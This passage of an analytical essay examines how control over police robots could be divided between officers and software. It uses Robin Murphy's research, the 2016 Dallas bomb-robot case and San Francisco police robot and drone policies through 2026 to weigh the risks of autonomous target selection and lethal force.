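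The study rejected "levels of autonomy", scales that rank machines by their independence. These scales draw attention to the computer instead of how it and its operator work together. They also imply that a machine stays at one level for a whole mission. The study recommended that designers decide which judgments the person makes and which the computer makes at each stage. For example, a drone might fly itself to a house but leave every decision about whom to watch to an officer.

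The study also described the true value of unmanned systems as extending what people can do, rather than providing "a direct human replacement." This is hard to reconcile with Murphy's description of the Dallas robot as a straight substitution. One chapter objective in her textbook, *Introduction to AI Robotics* (Murphy, 2019), is to discuss the "substitution myth", the mistaken belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else unchanged. The Dallas robot made possible an attack that the team considered suicidal for a person. Murphy may have been speaking loosely in a short interview, but her academic work supports her critics on this point.

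Her field studies also bear on more independent machines, because Murphy's Law predicts that people will often have to step in without good ways to do so. Woods, Tittle and colleagues (2004), in *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations*, suggest this is likely because developers underestimate how much a machine has to coordinate with people, and because machines are brittle when they follow instructions literally. A machine may carry out an order that no longer makes sense, which a person would usually notice and ask about.

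### Four ways to divide control

When an officer steers the robot, picks the target and fires, as in Dallas, Murphy's claim that the robot was a tool fits well. The officer's limited view and the decision to attack still need scrutiny, but nobody can blame the software for the choice of target.

A police robot could drive itself and leave the firing to an officer. Murphy's 2012 study suggests that she would welcome the self-driving, since it treated path planning as a proven technology and expressed hope that automation would reduce the load on operators. Driving and firing are fairly easy to separate when the weapon is a gun, but not when it is a bomb, because where the robot stops largely determines whom the blast kills. An officer would have to confirm the robot's position as well as press the button.

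Murphy's Law also suggests how this could go wrong. The robot might get stuck on debris halfway down a hallway while its operator is watching the gunman on another screen. The operator would have to take over at once, without having followed the route, and work out where the robot is, which way its arm points and who is nearby. An operator who had been steering all along would already know most of this.

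A robot that proposes a target for an officer to approve is a bigger step. The officer still makes the final decision, but the software chooses what to show them. Software that looks for people with rifles would have found several at the Dallas march, where some demonstrators were carrying them legally. Police published a photograph of one of them, Mark Hughes, as a suspect, although he was innocent. An officer who sees only the image the software flagged could easily repeat that mistake.

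Requiring an officer to approve the software's proposals is a safeguard only if the officer has other evidence and enough time to say no. Police in Dallas had both, but they didn't need software to identify the gunman. Police would be most tempted to use such software in a fast, confusing attack with many people running, when an officer would be least able to check its proposals. Murphy's defense of the police action in Dallas could extend to this arrangement if the officer kept an independent view of the scene, but not if the officer approved proposals without checking them.

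Finally, a robot might select a person and fire without anyone's approval. Most of Murphy's defense fails in this case. The robot would replace an officer's judgment as well as the officer's body, so the operator's decades of training would no longer inform the decision to kill. Her point about keeping people out of danger gives little support to autonomy, because remote control already keeps them out of danger. Autonomy would add safety only in special cases, such as when the robot loses radio contact.

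An autonomous armed robot that follows instructions literally is likely to do worst at the judgments required before using deadly force. American police may use such force only when they have no reasonable alternative, as Deeks explained, and only against someone who poses a serious threat or might escape arrest for a serious crime. To apply that standard in a mass shooting, the robot would have to tell a gunman from a victim who had grabbed his rifle, and recognize when someone was trying to surrender. Its speed would be an advantage, and someone could argue that it would save lives by reacting in seconds, with no frightened officer to make a mistake.

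*Beyond Asimov* implies that if an autonomous armed robot killed the wrong person, the people who programmed and deployed it would still be responsible. But investigators would have to judge decisions that programmers and police officials had made months earlier, when they didn't know whom the robot would face.

A robot could switch between these arrangements during a single standoff. It might drive itself through a building, then return to manual control near the gunman. A policy that requires only a "remote-controlled" robot would therefore be too vague. The policy should name who chooses the target, who confirms the robot's position and who fires.

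### Police robots since the vote

San Francisco's ban avoids much of this difficulty because it forbids deadly force regardless of who is in control. However, it appears in a section on remotely piloted ground robots, so it might not cover a ground robot that needed no pilot. State law would probably still cover such a robot if it were armed, since it separately requires approval for "weaponized aircraft, vessels, or vehicles of any kind", which the department says it does not have.

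The San Francisco Police Department rarely uses its ground robots. According to its *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026), officers used small throwable camera robots seven times in 2025, mostly to find suspects, and used the other robots only in training. No one was hurt. The department deployed drones far more often, about 1,122 times between January and August of that year.

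Autonomy is also entering the department's rules through drones. A draft order from February 2026, the San Francisco Police Department's *Department General Order 10.12* (2026), defines a drone as an aircraft "controlled remotely or autonomously" and instructs officers to treat it as "an extension of the member". A later draft, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), keeps the definition. Calling a drone an extension of an officer is close to Murphy's view of robots as tools, and it keeps responsibility with the officer. The description fits a drone that an officer steers or tells where to fly, but it would fit poorly if the drone chose whom to follow, even if it were unarmed.

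WORLD's *Policing robots make the rounds* reported in 2025 that several states had tried to regulate armed robots but none had passed a bill. Guariglia told the magazine that he also worried about unarmed robots, because they can collect more information than ordinary surveillance cameras. A ban on lethal force like San Francisco's does not limit that collection.
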